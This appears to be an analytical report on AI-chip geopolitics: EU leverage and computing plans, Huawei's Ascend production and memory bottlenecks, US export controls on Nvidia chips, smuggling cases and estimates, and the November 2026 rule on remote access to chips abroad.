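Since December 2023 the EU has been able to retaliate if another country uses trade or investment measures to force a policy on it or on a member state. It can impose tariffs, export restrictions, or limits on services, investment and public contracts. China's ban on Nexperia's exports seems to qualify, since Beijing wanted the Dutch order withdrawn. So does the MATCH Act, which threatens Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changes its own rules.

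The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether the case involves coercion, by a majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Countermeasures can follow only after negotiation. The first two stages can take six months, longer than the MATCH Act's 150 days and far longer than carmakers' stocks lasted in 2025.

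The EU came closest to using the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. He withdrew the threat before member states had to vote.

Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, which Intel and Micron need in order to expand, as do TSMC's factories in Arizona. But ASML cannot build those machines without parts made in San Diego, and a European government that cut off American chipmakers would be acting against an ally it needs for its defence. The threat is more believable against China, although each European country would have to expect that Beijing might cut off its yttrium supply next.

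### Computing centres that run on American chips

The EU is also trying to own more computing capacity. In 2025, the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", publicly backed data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Companies and governments from 16 member states responded with 76 proposals.

Almost all the chips would have to come from the United States. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and no European company sells a comparable one. Five gigafactories would need 500,000 chips, or about 8% of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to align its security rules with American ones.

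Such centres would still give Europe some control. A government that owns a cluster can decide who uses it, at what price and under which privacy law, and the chips would keep working for years if Washington blocked further sales. Renting from an American cloud company offers none of that security. But the centres cannot guarantee Europe the next generation of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let only ten EU countries buy freely, while the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced limits. BIS never enforced that rule and has repealed it, but it could write another without asking any European government.

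## How many AI chips China can make

China, unlike Europe, has its own AI chip designers and a foundry that can make their chips. Tom's Hardware cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. But Huawei, by far the largest of them, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, according to Epoch AI.

Even with a large share of the home market, Chinese companies would not make China self-sufficient unless they could meet the country's demand without foreign components. Many of Huawei's Ascend chips still contain South Korean memory. Parity with Nvidia would be harder still, because Huawei would have to produce as much total computing power, either with chips as good as Nvidia's or with a much larger number of weaker chips.

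### The designers and their backers

Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects roughly $12 billion in 2026. Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had revenue of 4.6 billion yuan (about $650 million) in the first nine months of 2025, about 25 times as much as a year earlier. Patel and colleagues say its chips are especially popular with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Hygon began with general-purpose processors under a licence from AMD and now also sells AI chips. Alibaba and Baidu design chips partly for their own data centres, as Google does.

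These companies largely compete for the same advanced wafers and memory, so another good Chinese designer gives customers more choice without adding many chips to the total.

State money goes mostly into chip factories. The third phase of China's national chip fund, Big Fund III, started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund has put about $2 billion into CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory (DRAM). The city of Hefei had provided 80% of CXMT's first 18 billion yuan and kept supporting it through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*. Huawei also spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Patel and colleagues rank it as the world's fourth-largest buyer that year, after it bought almost nothing in 2022.

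### What an Ascend chip can do

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has HBM and suits decode and training.

| Chip | Available | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 TB/s |
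| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | About 32,000 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 TB/s |

Huawei's 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, the chip it replaces. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire reads this as a possible sign that Chinese foundries are struggling to make powerful AI chips in volume. Huawei's move to smaller dies is consistent with that reading. However, the 950 also supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks, so the drop in performance is smaller for models that can use them.

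Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200. By Huawei's specifications, the chip has about half the H100's 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth. Its 4-bit speed roughly equals the H100's 8-bit speed, so that placement holds only for models that run well with 4-bit numbers.

The Ascend chips compare better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would still offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

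Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process will contribute little, so most of that fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. China has experienced packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, but failures in large packages are expensive. Epoch AI's model assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work, so a fifth of the HBM that goes into them is lost.

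### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical cables. The system can perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, but it uses nearly four times as much power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

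China can afford the extra electricity more easily than it can make better chips. A CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts, about 320 more than Nvidia racks with the same total speed. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $220,000 a year, or under 3% of the system's reported price of $8 million.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips. In a CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do that for 8,192 chips, so it groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 16 racks. Another layer of switches joins eight pods. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested. The design suits models with many experts spread across chips, because most of the messages between chips are tiny. Huawei has not published measurements of how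 well the system handles heavier traffic.

A SuperPoD also uses so many chips that all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Even with generous assumptions about production, McGuire expects Huawei to have made no more than about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 racks.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to make millions of Ascend dies a year, but that Huawei would not have enough HBM for them. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

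HBM starts out as ordinary DRAM. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each die, fills them with copper, grinds the die thinner and bonds it to the one below. Each added layer is another chance for the stack to fail. If each of eight layers has an 84% chance of working and connecting properly, only 25% of the stacks will work, compared with 72% if the chance is 96%.

The yields of CXMT and SK Hynix appear to differ by about that much. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the type of memory that the B300 uses, at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If each layer had an 84% chance of working, as in this example, a 12-layer stack would work only one time in eight. This may be why Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to have shorter stacks and 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

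CXMT is strong in ordinary memory and earned 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it has been slower to produce HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported in January 2026 that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese equipment had delayed mass production. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes the company's first small quantities of HBM3E. In October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. One Reuters source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

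CXMT decided to start production at such a low yield that it will have to discard or rework most of what it makes. Its HBM3E will probably cost more than the foreign product, but CXMT still has customers because the shortage would otherwise force many Chinese designers to leave finished logic dies unused.

Huawei's main substitute for HBM is the slower memory in its 950PR chip. Huawei calls this memory HiBL and presents it as a kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. CXMT could make such memory in large quantities by early 2026. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth.

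It is less clear where the HBM in the 950DT comes from. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source, and that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November.

### The 2024 control and the stockpile

BIS announced restrictions on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, and companies had until 31 December to comply. The rule covers stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which BIS said included all HBM then in production. It applies to South Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule.

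Samsung had few HBM customers among Western chip designers at the time, and it used the month between the announcement and the deadline to ship to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that it sent 7 million stacks in that month. Including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks.

Most of the Samsung memory was HBM2E, an older type in stacks of 16 gigabytes, which fits the 910C but not the 950DT. Epoch AI uses this to work out what Huawei had left:

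- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- A 910C needs eight stacks and the older 910B needs four. Huawei made about 610,000 and 300,000 of them in late 2024 and 2025. With a fifth of packages failing, they used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 saved some of the stockpile for 2026. The total of 430,000 depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei received 80% of the stacks. If it had received only 70%, the initial 280,000 would fall to about 150,000.

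### Smuggled memory

The 2024 rule restricts HBM sold on its own, but BIS judges a finished package by its processor. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) relays an account from The Information of how smugglers exploit this gap. A design firm orders processors too weak for any data centre, and packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea or Southeast Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to them. The packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China. Workshops there melt the solder, keep the memory and throw the processors away, though many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

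A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on South Korean memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

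### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column converts these counts to H100 equivalents using total processing performance (TPP). By this measure, a 950 equals about 0.51 H100s and a 910C about 0.79.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
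| 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share is 3.8%. Chips with foreign memory provide more than 40% of Huawei's computing power, and most of them depend on a stockpile that should run out this year.

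Half of the 1.5 million chips come from a reported production target for the 950PR, which Huawei may miss. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks optimistic given the reports from October and November. Without those chips, Huawei's share would be 3.3%. The smuggling estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI calls it highly speculative and bases it on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged more, they sold less memory than estimated, but smugglers may also use other routes.

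None of this changes the result much. The share is at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the same 1.5 million chips would equal 5% to 6% of Nvidia's output.

### How other estimates compare

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | – | – |
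| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

The Commerce Department's figure now looks far too low, and McGuire's high case for 2025 was closer than his median. Patel and colleagues expected production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign HBM. They thought the stockpile would run out by the end of 2025, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei built the 950PR around slower memory, which accounts for much of the difference. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000.

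This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and his colleagues work. McGuire's calculation is more independent. He starts from published production estimates and company roadmaps. His two cases differ by a factor of two in volume, but Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in both.

### A majority at home and 4% of Nvidia's output

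Estimates of market share in China depend on what analysts count. By units, IDC put Chinese companies at about 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025 and Nvidia at 55%. By revenue, Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to around 8% in the coming years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share in China is already zero. Unit counts give a small inference card the same weight as a large training chip, while revenue gives more weight to expensive chips, and neither measures computing power.

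If Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. If Chinese customers also obtained an illustrative 700,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips, Chinese suppliers would have 61% of their home market. If the foreign supply then stopped, their share would rise to 100% with no increase in production, and Chinese customers would have 39% less new compute.

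Sales figures also leave out unmet demand. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still cannot fully replace Nvidia's H200. According to Reuters, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised prices by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

### When chip performance becomes the limit

More Chinese HBM would help Huawei a great deal, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make using Chinese HBM alone:

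| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

By 2028, the two disadvantages are almost equal. After that, extra memory would help Huawei less unless its chips could do more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

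The date depends on CXMT improving its yields and raising its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. A delay would keep memory the main limit for longer. The date also depends on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but earlier reports put the figure at a terabyte, which would make Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte far smaller.

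Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a projection of only 1.41 million. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

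Huawei plans to improve its chips with LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more layers of logic and bonds them face to face. Tiny copper pads connect the layers, so some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die. Huawei is starting with phone processors, and reports that the first folded one, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. It says the chip can either use 41% less power or run at a 13% higher clock speed, depending on its settings.

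AI chips will be much harder than phone chips to make by stacking dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies will. If Huawei bonded untested dies in pairs, about 49% of the phone stacks and under 2% of the AI stacks would work. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat from each AI stack, compared with about ten in a phone.

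The first folded Ascend is due in 2030. Huawei can import many of the machines it needs, because US controls do not cover most bonding equipment. Two of the main suppliers are EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Chinese customers made up 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year.

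## Foreign chips that China buys, smuggles or rents

Chinese companies use large numbers of Nvidia chips as well as domestic ones. They buy some under US licences, smuggle others into China and rent many more in data centres abroad. Until November 2026, US law restricted who could possess an AI chip but mostly did not restrict remote use.

### Possession and access

A company possesses a chip if it controls the hardware, and has access to a chip if it can run programs on it, wherever it is. A Beijing laboratory that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia has access to them but does not possess them. It can train a model on them and keep the weights after the lease ends, but it cannot keep the computing power. The owner can end the contract, or a government can order the owner to end it. A chip in a Chinese data centre would keep working for years regardless of what the US government decided.

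The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network did not fall under its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. Some exporters were unsure whether this still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s for a site in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company, which could buy them without one.

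| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips for use in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Smuggling chips into China | Illegal | Illegal |
| Buying chips for a Chinese company's data centre abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Renting chips in a third country | Generally no licence needed | Supplier needs a licence above a threshold |
| Renting chips in the United States | No licence needed | No licence needed |

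### Chips made to fit the limits

The first US limits, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it had the equivalent of a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 just met both criteria. Nvidia slowed the chip's link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800, then did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Chinese customers lost some speed in large clusters, but each chip could do as much AI arithmetic as before.

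BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced link speed with performance density as a criterion. The rule also added a second, lower category for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside this category because its TPP of 2,368 was under 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 was under 3.2.

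| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 2 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 4 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. The H20 does arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's speed, which makes it poor for training and prefill. But it can be nearly 20% faster than the H100 in decode for a single user.

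### The H20 reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant licences. Donald Trump said in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

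By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia, on 31 July, to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden ways to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20, so sales did not recover after Washington reversed its three-month ban. They came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

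### The H200 and its conditions

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales revenue. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20. It also has more and faster memory than the H100.

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Instead of presuming that it would refuse a licence, it now considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits. The main conditions are:

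- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips in the United States before export.
- The recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.
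- The applicant lists any remote users based in, or owned from, China, Russia and six other places.

The volume cap still lets China buy a lot of compute. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers (an illustrative number), it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would provide 57% as much processing performance as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

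The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as a tariff. BIS still refuses licences by default when a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in Singapore. This is strange if Washington wants the chips to be where it can still influence their use.

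Beijing again decided how much the American permission would matter. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s in. Later that month, it reported that the government had approved a first batch for several large internet companies. Nvidia told investors in late February that Washington had licensed small quantities, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes the H200 among the chips that Chinese companies could legally import in December, but it is much less clear how many have arrived. Approving only some purchases would suit Beijing, because Chinese laboratories need the compute but Huawei also needs customers.

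### Smuggling cases

A smuggler usually needs a buyer who can legally own the chips. A company in a third country orders servers for its own data centre, then passes them on to China with papers that name a false user or misdescribe the goods. Nvidia typically sells to a server maker, so it may be two or three transactions away from the final user.

Some smuggled chips leave from the United States itself. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They said that company's purchases totaled about $2.5 billion and alleged that the defendants used dummy servers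 to deceive inspectors. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers that went to Malaysia.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may be larger still. According to Rogelberg, it may have funnelled chips worth $7.5 billion or more to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

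At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the Texas case involved about 3,200 chips, while the suspicions about Megaspeed concern around 150,000. Court cases show how smugglers work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many chips are smuggled in total, because one large case can involve more chips than dozens of small ones.

### What 1.5 gigawatts would mean

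Analysts estimate the total by comparing the number of chips that leave factories with the number they can find in data centres. SemiAnalysis says it has consistently found that shipments exceed the number of chips installed outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

The number of smuggled chips depends on whether the 1.5-gigawatt figure covers whole data centres or only the chips. If it covers whole data centres, which use about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, it would be enough to run 1.1 million H100s, or B300s equivalent to roughly two million H100s. Either number is larger than Huawei's expected production for 2026, although the smuggled chips presumably accumulated over several years. If the figure covers only the power the chips draw, the totals double.

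The public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because Taiwan records where it sends goods, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese company ships a server to Malaysia and someone there sends it on to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan.

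The gap is therefore good evidence that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not that anyone broke the law. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no special licence. Even a licensed H200 would widen the gap, because a chip made in Taiwan and tested in the United States could enter China as a Taiwanese product without appearing in Taiwan's exports to China.

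Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average of $350,000–450,000 per unit, about the price of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips. If an AI server costs $450,000 and an ordinary one $10,000, 89% of the units would have to be AI servers for the average to reach $400,000. If the AI units were instead complete racks worth $3.5 million each, they would need to make up only 11% of the total. In both cases AI hardware accounts for at least 98% of the value, so the price is strong evidence of what the shipments contain, provided that customs officials recorded values and quantities correctly. The H200 policy does not cover re-exports from Malaysia or Indonesia, so licensed H200s are unlikely to explain this part of the trade.

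The statistics alone do not account for 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 gigawatts if they were H100s and perhaps 0.5 if they were Blackwells. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt figure must therefore come from earlier years, other routes and the firm's private sources. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. The public data are stronger evidence for many billions of dollars of smuggling than for the 1.5-gigawatt total.

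### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were taking its best chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abandoned that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled."

Huang gave no total, so his admission does not confirm any particular estimate. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. But NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had learned, at some point after the investigation began, that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into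 some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres.

Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. That is true of chips that have been resold several times, but the argument is less persuasive when a large direct customer resists inspection.

The senators were also concerned about rental. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and called remote access "a feature of the last policy". He is right about the model that a training run produces,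 but the difference is large for a government that may later want to cut off the computing power.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide distribution of AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. The United States' closest allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. Most other countries faced limits, including a basic quota of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

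Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. Because of an executive order, that rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". The new term does not limit the rule to superhuman systems.

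Its most important part is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what someone will do with a product. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS considers applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

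"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, or about 220 B300s. At full speed, 760 H100s could in theory train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 97 days. At a more realistic 35% utilisation, it would take about nine months. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to catch the clusters that matter most for training.

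Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together linked data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so a provider can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among them. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for answering users' requests.

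The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations. It will also be difficult to check whether a customer qualifies, because the same chips can train a language model. A provider has to find out what its customer runs as well as who the customer is.

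A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption does not cover the end-use control, so an American cloud company renting a large cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance still has to consider that control. The rule's provisions for foundries and packaging companies make it harder to order new chips through the same countries.

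Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips that are already running, so it is relying on their owners' need to buy the next generation.

According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China. The government had had the power to restrict the chips for years, but officials disagreed about when to use it.

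### Early effects in Southeast Asia

Within days of the rule, Nvidia stopped delivering its most advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relays these reports from the *Financial Times*. A cloud executive complained that the 90 days were running out and nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

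In response, some bankers also stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to supply computing power to ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

These effects show how strongly companies fear losing their supply from Nvidia, but it is still unclear how much compute Chinese developers will lose, because BIS may grant licences and providers may move chips to countries outside the list. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote a study of Chinese compute for the Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects smuggling networks to shift towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

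### Chinese customers in American data centres

The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States. It requires a licence when chips leave the country or change use abroad, so it does not apply when ByteDance rents a chip in Virginia. Chinese companies may even build their own data centres in the United States, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

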